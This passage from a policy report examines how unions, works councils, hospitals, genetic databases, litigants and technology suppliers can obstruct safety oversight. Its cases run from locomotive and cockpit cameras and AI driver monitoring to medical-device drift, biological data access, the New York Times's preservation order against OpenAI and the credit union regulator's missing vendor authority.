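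| | Airliner cockpits | Passenger locomotives | Freight locomotives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour law | Railway Labor Act | Railway Labor Act | Railway Labor Act |
| Regulator could require cameras under its general powers | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Congress ordered cameras | No | Yes, in 2015 | No |
| Regulator requires cameras | No | Yes, by October 2027 | No |
| Employers installed them without a rule | Hardly at all | Some did | Yes, the large railways |

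### The unions' case and the investigators' reply

The unions' first objection is privacy. Crews spend whole shifts in a cab or cockpit, and much of what they say there has nothing to do with the job. In comments on the railway rule, the transport unions' joint department at the AFL-CIO, the American union federation, warned that microphones could record private conversations that later became public. BLET and SMART wanted the Federal Railroad Administration to ban sound recording in cabs altogether. In its final rule, *Locomotive Image and Audio Recording Devices for Passenger Trains* (2023), the agency answered that a locomotive is a workplace where crews have no expectation of privacy outside the toilet compartment. That may settle the legal question, but it does not address the discomfort of being filmed all day.

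They also fear that managers will use the recordings to punish people. A supervisor who dislikes an engineer could search hours of footage for a small breach of the rules. To prevent this, Congress forbade passenger railways from using recordings to retaliate against employees, and the FRA added safeguards against targeting individuals for tests. The unions opposed compulsory cameras on freight trains, but they asked the FRA to apply the safeguards wherever a freight railway had installed cameras voluntarily. The freight railways' association was the only commenter to object, and the FRA sided with it, leaving freight crews without the same protection. The agency said it expected freight railways to follow similar practices and could reject a railway's testing programme if it found retaliation.

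Pilots also worry about who else might obtain the footage. The FAA's committee wrote that earlier incidents had shown a clear cybersecurity threat to investigations. After a crash abroad, authorities might obtain the recording and use it to prosecute the crew. The committee wanted legal guarantees that only investigators could use the images, and only to investigate the accident.

Finally, the unions doubt that cameras do much for safety. ALPA has long played down what cockpit images would add to an investigation, and airliners already carry voice and flight data recorders. Some railway employers had similar doubts. The passenger railways' association, for example, said that sound recordings do little to prevent accidents because nobody listens to them in real time. The FRA searched the research literature for an estimate of how much cameras reduce accidents and could not find one.

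The investigators reply that images quickly establish what happened, which leaves more time to find out why. Recordings can also clear a crew. After an Amtrak train derailed at DuPont, Washington, in December 2017, recordings from the cab helped the NTSB rule out phone use and a brief conversation between the crew as causes. The FRA reasonably thought one accident was a weak basis for requiring microphones, but the case shows that recordings can protect the people in them. In response to concerns about misuse, investigators point to stronger legal protection. Canada and the UN's aviation body changed their rules to keep cockpit images confidential, although the Canadian board conceded in 2014 that resistance remained strong.

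In closing its file, the Canadian board also judged the remaining risk to be low, partly because other recordings continue to help investigators. This weakens the case for cockpit cameras considerably. The case for locomotives is better, because the FRA's rule would not have to achieve much to be worth its cost. The agency estimated the net cost at between $40.2 million and $85.3 million over ten years. US transport officials then valued a prevented death at roughly $10 million, so the cameras would break even if they prevented

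$40.2m ÷ $10m ≈ 4 deaths, or at the higher cost $85.3m ÷ $10m ≈ 9 deaths,

in a decade. Chatsworth alone killed 25 people. Nobody has shown that cameras would prevent even four deaths, but four is a plausible number.

The unions and the FRA might have come closer to agreement if the cameras had been meant only for investigating accidents, since investigators need the recordings only after an accident. But the FRA expected most of the safety benefit to come from deterrence, because crews would know that supervisors might look at the footage at any time. Sealing the recordings until a crash would have met most of the unions' objections but lost most of that benefit. The two sides therefore disagreed about the feature that was supposed to make the cameras effective, much as the longshoremen at Camden did about the hats.

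### How far the 2015 statute explains the difference

The statute explains why the FRA issued a rule and the FAA did not. Both agencies had the power to require cameras before 2015, and neither had used it. Once Congress ordered cameras in passenger trains, the FRA required them but declined nearly everything that Congress had left to its discretion. It chose not to require microphones in passenger cabs, which unions and the passenger railways' association opposed. It also left out freight trains, although in May 2015 it had planned to cover them. The main reason it gave in its 2019 proposal was that the statute did not mention freight. Without the statute, the FRA might therefore have written a broader rule, though it is hard to say whether that rule would have survived the objections.

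Aviation has a small example of the same effect. The FAA's committee was asked to consider whether airlines should replace their voice recorders with ones that keep 25 hours of sound. After Congress ordered the change in 2024, the committee turned to timetables, cost and the supply of equipment. Congress had not ordered cockpit cameras, and the committee was still working out what conditions the FAA should meet before requiring them.

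Freight trains have cameras because the large freight railways wanted them, partly to check whether crews followed operating rules, and not because of the statute. These railways told the FRA that they would soon have about 20,500 cameras facing their crews even without a rule, and they were prepared to go to court for them, as Kansas City Southern did. Small freight railways had less use for the cameras, and the FRA estimated that only about 1% had any facing the crew. Airlines have shown no comparable interest, and a union hardly needs a veto over a measure its employer does not want.

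The rail and cockpit camera cases differ in other ways too. Legislators could easily understand the Chatsworth engineer's texting and imagine a camera preventing it. Regulators also wanted international agreement on cockpit cameras, since airliners cross borders and few American trains do. The FAA never issued a camera rule, so the pilots never refused to comply with one. Their influence came earlier, in committees and in the agency's own doubts about cost and privacy. The FAA might have declined to act even if the pilots had been indifferent, so cockpit cameras may not be an example of a union veto.

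### AI cameras in vans, buses and trucks

Most of the older cameras recorded hours of footage that nobody watched. Newer ones come with software that analyzes all of it, sounds an alarm when the driver looks away from the road, and sends a score to a manager. The alarm may prevent a crash, but the unions also have more reason to worry about discipline, because the manager no longer has to look for mistakes.

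The parcel company UPS uses equipment from the American supplier Lytx in both the United States and Sweden, with very different results. When UPS began fitting Lytx units to its American vans, *UPS Installs On-Truck Surveillance Cameras*, by Teamsters for a Democratic Union, reported that the units could record drivers continuously and stream the video live. The group is a dissident faction in the Teamsters, the union that represents UPS drivers, and it wanted the union to act before UPS turned those functions on.

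The Teamsters' 2023 contract bars UPS from filming or recording sound inside the cab, according to the text in Teamsters Local 89's *2023 National Master Agreement TA* (2023). If a device includes a camera facing the driver, UPS must disable it and prove this to the union on request. Sensors may still monitor drivers and sound an alarm when they are distracted, but UPS may use what the sensors detect for coaching only during initial training and the first 30 days. It may not use sensor data or the outward-facing cameras for discipline. Except in cases of dishonesty, it also may not discipline anyone based only on location tracking and similar data. UPS must give the union at least 45 days' notice of new technology, according to the Teamsters' *UPS National Master TA Highlights* (2023). Members ratified the agreement by a large margin, and it runs until 2028, according to Bloomberg Law's *UPS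 Agrees to Cap Driver Buyout Offers in Teamsters Settlement* (2026).

The contract has not settled the dispute. UPS said the device in the cab cannot record video or sound, according to FreightWaves' *UPS testing of telematics tools draws ire of union dissident group*. Yet the dissident group, Teamsters for Democratic Union, relays reports in *Outward Cameras and In-Cab Sensors* that managers in some areas have called in experienced drivers over the alarms. The group considers this a breach and advises drivers to file grievances. The Teamsters' 2022 to 2026 agreement with the parcel company DHL contains almost the same ban on driver-facing cameras.

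In Sweden, where UPS began installing the cameras in 2025, the drivers' union Transport tried to stop them in national talks. A Swedish employer must negotiate before making an important change, but if the talks fail it can usually decide alone. The union's negotiator, Gustaf Järsberg, told the newspaper Arbetet that UPS had walked out because it found the union's questions too awkward. According to Arbetet's *UPS-förare övervakas av AI som sätter poäng* (2026), the software gives drivers points for each deviation, and a driver with too many points has to see a manager and may have a trainer ride along. One anonymous driver said the constant alarms had caused stress and more accidents, but she gave no figures. About 50 drivers have asked the Swedish data protection authority to examine whether the cameras are legal.

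Järsberg said the union objected to the system sending information on drivers' behaviour to their employer, not to safety systems in general. The American contract solved this problem by keeping the alarm and removing the footage. The two countries' outcomes probably differed more because of the Teamsters' bargaining power, backed by the threat of a national strike, than because drivers wanted different things.

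A dispute in Toronto ended with the cameras in place and limits on their use. School bus drivers at Stock Transportation voted 98% in favour of a strike in April 2026, over pay and the company's move to a new AI camera system from Samsara. The two sides settled before the strike was due to begin on 9 May. Under the agreement announced by Unifor (2026), the drivers' union, the company may not discipline anyone based only on an automated alert or score, and must look at the footage first. It cannot store biometric data that would allow facial recognition. The agreement also limits how long the company keeps footage, who can see it and when managers can watch live.

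Individual workers can sometimes block a safety measure themselves. Illinois requires a company to get each person's written consent before it collects face scans and similar data, and sets damages of $1,000 for each violation, or $5,000 if it was intentional or reckless. A driver sued HMD Trucking under this law over its driver-facing cameras. The company argued that the law would prevent it from improving public safety if drivers refused consent. Land Line's *Truckers celebrate win in driver-facing camera case* reports that a federal judge let the case proceed and the company settled on undisclosed terms. The company's argument seems overstated, because the law lets an employer make consent a condition of the job, so a driver who refuses may have to work somewhere else.

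The AI in these cases monitored workers for distraction or fatigue, so the workers were not blocking a measure meant to control an AI system. The disputes are evidence of how workers react to AI that records them, and logs and oversight systems often record workers too. But there is little evidence that unions have obstructed AI safety measures themselves. Arbitration awards might provide some, but they are often private. A closer case could arise with partly self-driving vehicles, where a camera on the driver is one way to check that somebody is ready to take over. UPS could not use such a camera under its present contract, though it could use a sensor that sounds an alarm.

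### Works councils and the AI Act's logs

The EU's AI Act will link AI safety to workplace monitoring much more directly. Its list of high-risk systems includes AI that evaluates workers' performance and behaviour, so a system that scores drivers would probably qualify, as would the warehouse agent. Article 26 will then require the employer to keep logs, inform workers, and put trained people with real authority in charge of human oversight. In Germany, keeping those logs can itself require the works council's consent.

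In January 2024, Hamburg's labour court refused a works council's request to stop an employer from letting staff use ChatGPT. The employees were using their own accounts in a web browser, and the employer could not see what they typed, so the court found that it could not use the system to monitor them. If the employer had provided the accounts and kept logs of their use, as a careful company might for safety reasons, it would probably have needed the council's consent. Employers therefore have an unfortunate incentive to keep no records, since this lets them avoid the council altogether.

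For high-risk systems, the AI Act may remove the council's power to refuse the log outright. Section 87 gives the council a say only where no statute already settles the matter. In September 2022 the Federal Labour Court applied this rule to a works council that wanted to make an employer introduce electronic time recording. The court held that employers already had a legal duty to record working time, so the council had no say over whether to record it, though it could still have a say over how. By the same reasoning, a council could not forbid a log that Article 26 requires, but it could negotiate over who reads the log, for what purpose, and whether names appear in it.

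The AI Act, however, expressly allows member states to keep laws that protect workers better where employers use AI, and a council could reasonably argue that section 87 is such a law. No court has had to decide this, since the logging duty does not apply yet. Even if the reading that favours employers is correct, a council that disliked the terms could take them to conciliation, and the employer would have to allow time for that before its deadline.

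Human oversight raises a similar difficulty. A log of each time a supervisor overruled the AI also shows which supervisors do so often and whose interventions slowed the work down. Supervisors who expect trouble for stopping the system will stop it less often, so a council that insists on keeping the log out of performance reviews may improve oversight. German councils also have a say over staff training, and in larger companies they can object on limited grounds when an employer moves someone into a new job. They could use both rights to delay the appointment of the AI's supervisors, or equally to ask for more training than the employer had planned.

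## Hospitals, rights holders and other data holders

A works council bargains over records that the employer creates, but many other safety measures depend on records that someone else created, which the regulated party has never seen and may have no right to see. For example, a developer can be willing to test its system but unable to do so because the correct answers it needs to check the system's outputs are in a hospital's files.

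### Safety measures that need other people's data

To learn whether a system works less well for older patients or for one ethnic group, a tester needs the correct answer for each person and that person's age or ethnicity. An overall accuracy figure is not enough. Curl and Rozenshtein note that researchers have identified at least 21 mathematical definitions of fairness, many of them incompatible, and that a tester usually needs results for each group to apply them. Other safety measures need different data from different holders.

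| Safety measure | Data it needs | Who usually holds the data |
|---|---|---|
| Testing for bias | Correct answers, and the group each person belongs to | Hospitals, employers, banks, public bodies |
| Checking accuracy at a new site | Recent cases from that site, with their outcomes | The site |
| Watching for decline after release | A steady supply of outcomes | The sites that use the system |
| Testing for dangerous knowledge | Expert material on what a harmful answer would contain | Government laboratories and specialist researchers |
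| Keeping hazardous material out of training sets | Control over who can download it | Public databases and the laboratories that supply them |

A data holder can block tests and monitoring by withholding its data, whereas a database can block efforts to keep hazardous material out of training sets by making its data public.

Testing AI models for dangerous knowledge depends on a small number of people. *Deterrence by Resilience* (2026), from Harvard's Belfer Center, recommends compulsory tests of whether a model could help somebody make or modify a pathogen. It also recommends that the regulator consult experts at the US health and defence departments and the national laboratories. A handful of laboratories hold most of the data on pathogens, on varying terms. For now, the government's testing centre can assess models only if their developers volunteer. The review the president ordered in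 June 2026 is also voluntary and covers cybersecurity but not biology.

### How a hospital's data decides whether a device still works

Medical AI shows most clearly how a regulator can have power over one party while another has the evidence. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates the company that makes a medical device. Take software that flags brain scans that may show bleeding:

1. Before the sale, the maker tests the software on old scans whose diagnosis is known. In the FDA's *Request For Public Comment* (2025), the agency wrote that many AI devices get mainly this kind of test, or a fixed benchmark, and that neither is designed to predict how a device behaves in a changing clinic. It did not say how many.
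2. A hospital installs the software. Its patients and scanners differ from those in the test, and they go on changing, as do its doctors' habits. The FDA calls such changes "data drift" and warns that they can make a device less accurate or more biased.
3. The software flags a scan, and the device's log records the flag. Whether the patient was really bleeding emerges later, from a radiologist's reading, an operation or a second admission. Hospital staff enter it in the patient's electronic record, which usually runs on another company's software.
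4. The maker wants to compare the flags with the diagnoses. It needs the hospital to release the diagnoses, and it may need the record vendor to help extract them.

If the hospital refuses, the maker still has the device's logs, but these can look normal while the device gets worse. Suppose that 20 of every 1,000 scans show bleeding. In its first year, the software catches 18 of these and wrongly flags 50 patients without bleeding, so the log shows 68 flags. Two years later, it catches 14 and wrongly flags 54. The log again shows 68 flags, so the maker would need the patients' diagnoses to see that the share of bleeds caught has fallen from 90% to 70%.

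The maker also needs a lot of them. These figures are invented, but the statistics are standard. If the software catches 14 of 20 bleeds, the margin of error on that 70% is roughly

2 × √(0.7 × 0.3 ÷ 20) ≈ 0.20,

so the true figure could still be 90%. With 100 bleeds the margin shrinks to about 9 percentage points, enough to show that something is wrong. At 20 bleeds per 1,000 scans, that takes 5,000 scans with known outcomes, or five months at a hospital that does 1,000 a month. To run the same check on a group that makes up a tenth of the patients, the maker needs 50,000 scans. That is more than four years' work at one hospital or five months' at ten.

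One hospital's refusal therefore matters more for some measures than for others. A maker that wants to know whether its software fails a particular ethnic group can probably use data from any ten willing hospitals with enough patients from that group. But checking whether the software still works at a particular hospital requires that hospital's own data, so the hospital can block the check, and its own patients bear the risk.

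So far the FDA has responded by inviting comments, until 1 December 2025, on how companies and clinics measure the performance of AI devices in real use. Among other things, it asked which data they rely on, such as health records, device logs or patients' own reports, and how they handle records that are incomplete or that different systems cannot exchange. It also asked what barriers they had met and how they protect patients' privacy. The agency stressed that the request was not draft or final guidance and did not propose any change in policy. A device maker could use its reply to complain about a hospital that would not share outcomes, but the request did not oblige any hospital to share them.

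### Why a hospital might refuse, and how to test without taking the data

A hospital may have practical reasons to refuse to share health records. According to the Belfer Center, hospitals and data companies release these records under data use agreements that comply with HIPAA, the US health privacy law. Each release therefore requires a contract, and a hospital that gets one wrong may be liable. Someone also has to match each of the AI system's flags to a diagnosis made weeks later, and this work mostly helps the system's maker meet its own obligations.

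The Belfer Center describes a growing trade in biological datasets, which their owners license as training material for AI. A hospital that could sell its records has less reason to give them away for monitoring, and it may suspect that a software maker asking for test data will also use it to build the next product. Comparing the software's results with patient outcomes can also embarrass the hospital, for example by showing that a doctor overlooked a bleed the software had flagged.

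Privacy law can remove one of these obstacles without removing the others. Article 10(5) of the EU AI Act, for example, governs how developers may use data for bias testing, but it doesn't require a hospital to share its records. To make the hospital share them, a legislature needs a rule that compels disclosure or forbids obstruction, like the US ban on blocking the sharing of health information.

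Where privacy is the main objection, the device maker may not need to receive the data. Health researchers already use "trusted research environments", secure computer systems in which approved users run their programs on the data without taking copies away. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) cites OpenSAFELY in England and a national collection of COVID-19 records in the United States as examples. In some of these environments, staff check every result before it leaves the system. A device maker could run its comparison there and receive only a table of hits and misses by age group. Anthropic's redesign of its logging takes a similar approach, with the scanning software examining transcripts in the customer's own storage.

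However, these environments are expensive to run, according to Bloomfield and colleagues, who want Congress to pay for a shared one so that small laboratories can afford to comply. They are discussing the training of large models, though, and a monthly comparison of flags with diagnoses needs far less computing power. A small hospital would probably have more trouble finding the staff to match and check the records.

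### Databases that would have to close their doors

The regulator would want holders of hazardous biological data to share less of it. The developers of two biology models, ESM3 and Evo 2, left certain virus data out of training to make the models less useful for designing a dangerous virus. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, found that leaving out such data weakens a model on viruses and largely spares its other abilities, but that the effect does not last if somebody can obtain the missing data and continue training the model. Filtering the data therefore depends on whoever controls access to it, as well as on the developer.

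The databases of the International Nucleotide Sequence Database Collaboration (INSDC) hold much of the world's genetic sequence data. Its members are a Japanese research organisation, a European laboratory and the US National Library of Medicine. They commit to "free and unrestricted access" for the public and regularly copy new records to one another. If the American database locked a record, users could still download it from the European one, so a restriction works only if every organisation that holds a copy agrees to it. By contrast, a maker testing for bias needs data from only ten hospitals and can use any that are willing.

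Several American proposals since 2025 would change who decides how biological data is handled. In 2025 the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, an advisory body that Congress created, recommended a central office to manage and secure the data. The Belfer Center found in August 2026 that the United States still had no federal framework for judging the data's risks. The center wants common rules for sorting datasets by risk, modelled on those of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research. The NIH requires a committee's approval for access to the more sensitive records in its database of human genetic and health data, and it lets researchers use the most sensitive ones only online.

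Bloomfield and colleagues propose the most detailed plan, which would sort biological data into five levels. The lowest level would cover the vast majority of the data, without restrictions. Higher levels would require users to identify themselves and then to get approval for each use, and researchers could work with data at the top two levels only inside secure environments. An independent Pathogen Data Board would write the rules. Developers now decide for themselves what to leave out. Euronews (2026) reported that more than 100 researchers have backed restrictions on a small subset of new biological data.

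This plan largely avoids a confrontation with the databases, because a regulator would have to reach scientists and their laboratories instead. It covers only new data, since nobody can recall records that people have already downloaded. Scientists would classify their data before collecting it, and an oversight committee would review the decision. INSDC already refuses genomic data that needs controlled access, so restricted data would presumably go to a secure platform, and the open databases could carry on as before.

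American agencies have had trouble reaching them as well. The NIH's safety guidelines for genetic engineering bind only institutions that take its grants, and so do US policies on research that could be misused. When the White House set rules in 2024 for screening orders of synthetic DNA, it too could bind only recipients of federal money. A company that pays for its own research could ignore all of these. Bloomfield and colleagues therefore want Congress to bind every scientist, though they would accept NIH rules as a stopgap. Other countries would also need similar rules, because open data crosses borders freely. (A law on what scientists may publish would also have to respect free-speech limits.)

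Many scientists have good arguments against restrictions of this kind. *Responsible AI in biotechnology*, a review article, notes that the World Health Organization considers sharing pathogen genomes crucial for detecting and responding to epidemics. It also cites experts who doubt that withholding the data would achieve much, since design methods often rely on unrelated or widely available data. Earlier controls have also frustrated scientists. NIH committees can take months to decide on requests for genetic data, and researchers have complained that some decisions seem arbitrary and are nearly impossible to appeal.

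A University of Virginia blog post, *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), raises the most awkward case for the five-level plan, which its author admires. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift restrictions on any pathogen causing a significant outbreak, and guarantee scientists a quick decision and an appeal to a neutral body. That would help once officials have recognised an outbreak. But in the first days, when a few laboratories have an unfamiliar virus and nobody knows whether it will spread, scientists may need to share data before anyone has lifted the restrictions.

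### What the databases say about checking their users

In July 2026, the databases had to take a position on a milder measure, which would require everyone who downloads a sequence to register and accept binding terms. Developing countries wanted this during talks on an annex to the WHO's Pandemic Agreement. The annex is meant to ensure that countries that share pathogen samples and sequences get something back, such as vaccines or money. The talks were not about AI, but any control on hazardous data would require at least registration.

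In *WHO* (2026), an article for the campaign group Third World Network, Ramakrishnan and Shashikant report that speakers for the INSDC databases objected to being asked to police their users. The group favours registration and the article relies on unnamed delegates, so it may not represent the databases' position fairly. The officials who ran the preparatory talks described both positions more neutrally in *Pre-IGWG7 informals outcomes* (2026). Some countries considered registration essential for accountability, while others saw it as a barrier to research and to data exchange between systems. The officials also asked whether different kinds of user could face different requirements.

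According to Ramakrishnan and Shashikant, the EU, Norway, Japan and Switzerland opposed registration on grounds of technical feasibility, but the databases' presentations convinced several delegates that it was feasible. Most of the databases suggested searching patents and regulatory filings afterwards for signs that somebody had used a sequence, and later conceded that this would be hard. These searches would not catch misuse, because somebody building a weapon does not file a patent. In a February 2026 letter, the advocacy group IT for Change argued for registration on security grounds, saying that anonymous access to pathogen sequences makes deliberate and accidental misuse significantly more likely.

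The databases' fear of becoming gatekeepers has some basis. GISAID, a database of virus sequences that was more sympathetic to the developing countries' demands, supplied a regular feed of coronavirus data to Nextstrain, a project that tracks how viruses evolve, until October 2025. In *Joint response to GISAID regarding termination of SARS-CoV-2 data feeds*, Bedford and Neher (2026) wrote for Nextstrain that they did not expect the feed to return and had indefinitely paused the analyses that relied on it. They could continue weekly updates of a separate set of analyses only because INSDC's data is open to everyone. A holder with the power to refuse dangerous users could also refuse public health agencies, which might not want to depend on its goodwill during an epidemic.

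### How a newspaper stopped OpenAI from deleting chats

A claim over data can also stop a company from deleting it. In late 2023 The New York Times sued OpenAI, alleging that it had trained its models on the newspaper's articles without permission. The newspaper wanted to examine what ChatGPT had told its users, and in May 2025 Ona Wang, a federal magistrate judge in New York, ordered OpenAI to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted", according to Engadget's *OpenAI no longer has to preserve all of its ChatGPT data*. Deletion protects users' privacy because nobody can steal or misuse a deleted conversation. OpenAI called the order an overreach and appealed, but had to keep the chats in the meantime.

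The Times's objection counted because it had a legal claim and the court had power over OpenAI, a party to the case. The Times itself had no power over OpenAI's servers, whereas the longshoremen at Camden could leave their hard hats off without going to court. OpenAI's users had the most at stake but were not parties, and OpenAI argued for their privacy while also defending itself.

The duty ended by agreement under the *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025), which let OpenAI resume deleting new material from 26 September 2025 but required it to keep what it had already set aside. OpenAI said in an update to *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) that it also no longer had to keep any conversations from the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom. The New York Times was still demanding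 data from April to September 2025.

The two sides also fought over how many chats the news organisations and authors suing OpenAI could read. *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit* (Lee, 2026) describes how the news organisations asked for 120 million logs and accepted OpenAI's offer of 20 million. In October 2025 OpenAI then proposed instead to search the 20 million for the plaintiffs' works and hand over only the matches. Judge Wang refused, and District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her ruling on 5 January 2026. Part of OpenAI's defence is fair use, which allows some copying without permission and depends partly on whether the copy harms the market for the original. Chats that never quote an article can still show whether people use ChatGPT as a substitute for a newspaper.

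Judge Stein accepted that users had "sincere" privacy interests, but he thought three safeguards protected them well enough. The sample was a tiny fraction of the tens of billions of logs that OpenAI had kept, OpenAI would remove identifying information, and an existing court order restricted how the other side could use the material. He also gave weight to users' choice to send their words to OpenAI. The safeguards would transfer easily to medical AI, since a hospital could release a sample of outcomes, without patients' names, to a designated team at the device maker. But the point about choice would not carry over, because hospital patients have much less choice about what goes into their records.

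In July 2026 the news organisations accused OpenAI of deleting ChatGPT logs and hiding tools that could search their content, and asked the court to punish it, according to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*. OpenAI denied breaching a preservation order. The sanctions could bar it from relying on the 20 million chats in its defence, according to Moreno (2026), in *OpenAI Fights Sanctions Bid In News Copyright MDL*. In November the publishers, who assert rights in 10.8 million works, were still waiting for a ruling on the main claims, according to Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*.

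The case is a warning to companies deciding whether to keep safety logs, because litigants may want the logs for reasons unrelated to safety. Suppose a bank keeps 30 days of its staff's conversations with Claude in its own storage, as Anthropic's redesign requires. A former employee who sues the bank would probably ask for them, and a judge could order the bank to stop deleting them on schedule. If a lawyer advises the bank to log as little as possible, this risk may be a reason, even if the bank cites privacy.

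## Agencies that could not reach the party that mattered

AI regulators are too new to have much experience with uncooperative third parties, but older American agencies have plenty. The agencies protecting credit unions, offshore oil platforms, the power grid and patients' records each depended partly on companies they had no legal authority over. Congress eventually closed this gap for patients' records, and Texas partly closed it for the gas suppliers that power plants rely on. The regulators of credit unions and offshore drilling still lack the power they wanted.

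### The credit union regulator's lapsed power

A credit union takes deposits and makes loans like a bank, but its customers own it. The National Credit Union Administration (NCUA) supervises American credit unions and insures their members' savings. Many credit unions are small, have volunteer boards, and buy much of their technology from outside companies, including the core system that records every account and payment. Some of these suppliers are "credit union service organizations", which credit unions own wholly or in part. About 93% of credit unions used at least one such organization at the end of 2020, according to NCUA's *Third-Party Vendor Authority* (2022).

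NCUA wanted to examine the suppliers because it could not fully check a credit union without doing so. The paper gives the example of a fraud that cost the insurance fund $170 million, at the time the largest ever failure of an ordinary credit union. The managers hid fictitious loans behind faults in the data processing system, some real and some made up. The system's supplier was a small company with 35 credit union clients. The system's poor reports on wire transfers also helped conceal that money was leaving the country. An examiner who can inspect only the credit union has to rely largely on the reports from such a system.

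Bank regulators, by contrast, can reach the outside companies that banks hire. Under the Bank Service Company Act of 1962, when a bank hands a service to an outside company, its regulators can examine and regulate that service as if the bank were performing it on its own premises. A bank therefore cannot avoid oversight of its record-keeping by outsourcing it. The bank also has to notify its regulator of the contract. The three federal bank regulators examine the most important technology suppliers together and produce a single report, which spares the supplier three separate visits.

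Congress gave NCUA a similar power in March 1998, when governments feared that computers would fail at the turn of the century. The Examination Parity Act let the agency examine credit unions' suppliers, but that power expired on 31 December 2001.

### What NCUA tried instead

For years NCUA asked suppliers to accept voluntary reviews by its examiners. Several declined. Others accepted a review but rejected the resulting advice, and several refused to improve their network security or their protection of members' information. The agency stopped these reviews in 2013. NCUA's paper does not give the suppliers' reasons, though a company might reasonably hesitate to open its systems to an agency that has no authority over it and might share its findings with the company's customers.

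NCUA also relied on other agencies' powers. After 2001 it continued to take part informally in the bank regulators' joint examinations. In 2016 the bank regulators ended its participation because NCUA had no statutory authority to examine suppliers.

NCUA had a third route to the service organisations. A credit union that owns part of one must have a contract that gives NCUA access to the organisation's books. NCUA cannot enforce this access directly, but it can put pressure on the credit unions that invested, for example by making them sell their stake. This punishes a credit union for its supplier's conduct and does not repair the supplier's systems.

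Meanwhile NCUA kept asking Congress for the power, and its chairmen raised it in testimony in 2004, 2010, 2011, 2018, 2019 and 2021. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, raised the matter in 1999, before the power expired, and again in 2003 and 2015. The Financial Stability Oversight Council, on which the main US financial regulators sit, supported the request in every annual report from 2015 to 2021. NCUA's inspector general and the International Monetary Fund agreed. NCUA's proposed amendment consists of three short edits to the existing law, one of which deletes the expiry clause, so drafting was not the obstacle.

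A House committee approved a bill in the 2021–2022 Congress, but the full House never voted on it, according to FedScoop's *Financial regulators would get more authority over tech providers under House bill*. Todd Harper, then NCUA's chairman, was still asking Congress to restore the power 22 years after it lapsed. In *NCUA has a regulatory blind spot; Congress must act to eliminate it*, he named cybersecurity and this missing power as the two things that kept him awake at night.

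### Outages and the reports that reach NCUA

In late November 2023, a ransomware attack on Ongoing Operations, a cloud provider for credit unions, caused outages at about 60 of them. NCUA had no power to examine the company or demand its account of the attack. It had to rely on what the company chose to disclose and on the affected credit unions, which might know little more than that their systems had stopped. NCUA had warned of this problem in its 2022 paper. When a supplier serves only credit unions, the bank regulators have no authority over it either, so federal financial regulators might not hear of an incident in time to judge how far it will spread.

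A rule that took effect in September 2023 improved matters somewhat by requiring credit unions to report serious cyber incidents to NCUA within 72 hours. They reported 1,072 in the first year, and about seven in ten involved a supplier. Each affected credit union files its own report, so a single attack like the one on Ongoing Operations can add dozens to the total. Suppliers are clearly involved in a large share of the incidents that credit unions report, but they may account for a much smaller share of the separate failures behind those reports.

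The problem came up again in 2026. *Overheated data center knocked 23 credit unions offline* (Pape, 2026) reported that NCUA had told a federal council nine months before the outage that it might no longer need the power to examine suppliers like the one that failed. An examiner might have noticed weak cooling or the lack of a working backup site. But suppliers that bank regulators examine also have outages, so it is unclear whether examination would have prevented this one.

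### How AI widens the gap

At a congressional hearing in May 2022, Kelly Lay, NCUA's director of examination, asked for power over the companies that supply credit unions with AI, according to CU Times' *NCUA Details Its AI Programs, Asks Congress for Third-Party Vendor Authority* (2022). GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) also connected AI to the question of authority over vendors, reporting that credit unions used other companies' AI models to process data, make lending decisions, test their finances and answer customers, and typically could not afford to build their own.

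Suppose a credit union buys an AI model that scores loan applications. An NCUA examiner wants to know whether it has been tested for bias, on what data, and whether the supplier has changed it since. The credit union probably cannot answer, because it did not build the model. It can ask the supplier, but if the supplier withholds the answer as a trade secret, NCUA can only criticise the credit union for using a model it does not understand. If the customer were a bank, its regulator could examine the supplier's work directly.

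GAO therefore repeated its 2015 recommendation that Congress consider granting the power. It also found a weakness that NCUA could fix itself. NCUA's guidance on managing model risk dated from October 2016 and covered only models of interest rate risk, although credit unions also used models for lending and fraud detection. The bank regulators' guidance covers all types of model, including AI. NCUA generally agreed to address the weakness. With better guidance, a credit union would at least know what to ask its AI supplier before signing a contract.

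### Whether credit unions can check their own suppliers

The credit union industry has mostly opposed the new power. It argues that credit unions choose their suppliers, negotiate the contracts and can switch to others, and that NCUA already examines how well they manage this. Brad Thaler of NAFCU, a trade association, said in 2022 that the agency had the tools it needed to get information about suppliers (NAFCU, 2022). NAFCU's *HFSC AI Task Force discusses granting the NCUA with third party vendor* reports that he also objected to the cost, which credit unions and their 130 million members would ultimately bear.

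Kyle Hauptman, NCUA's chairman when GAO finished its audit, told the auditors that the power might reduce the quality and quantity of services available to credit unions and create financial and operational risks for them. This could happen if a small supplier decided that the credit union market was not worth the trouble of federal examinations.

These objections are serious, but the gap is narrower than it first appears, because bank regulators already examine large suppliers that serve both banks and credit unions. NCUA cannot examine companies that serve only credit unions, or take part in the joint examinations of suppliers that also serve banks.

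The claim that existing tools are enough is harder to accept, because NCUA relied on voluntary cooperation for more than a decade and suppliers refused it. A small credit union also has little bargaining power. Take a supplier with 35 clients, like the one in the $170 million fraud, and suppose that each client pays $20,000 a year and that better security would cost $300,000. If one client threatens to leave, the supplier risks losing $20,000 a year and may prefer to let it go. If all 35 made the threat together, the supplier would risk

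35 × $20,000 = $700,000 a year,

and the better security would be the cheaper choice. These prices are invented, but they illustrate why 35 separate checks can achieve less than one. An examiner who told all the clients about the same weakness would come close to making the joint threat for them. For ordinary suppliers, NCUA's 2022 paper asked only for the power to examine. It wanted power to order repairs as well at the service organisations that credit unions own.

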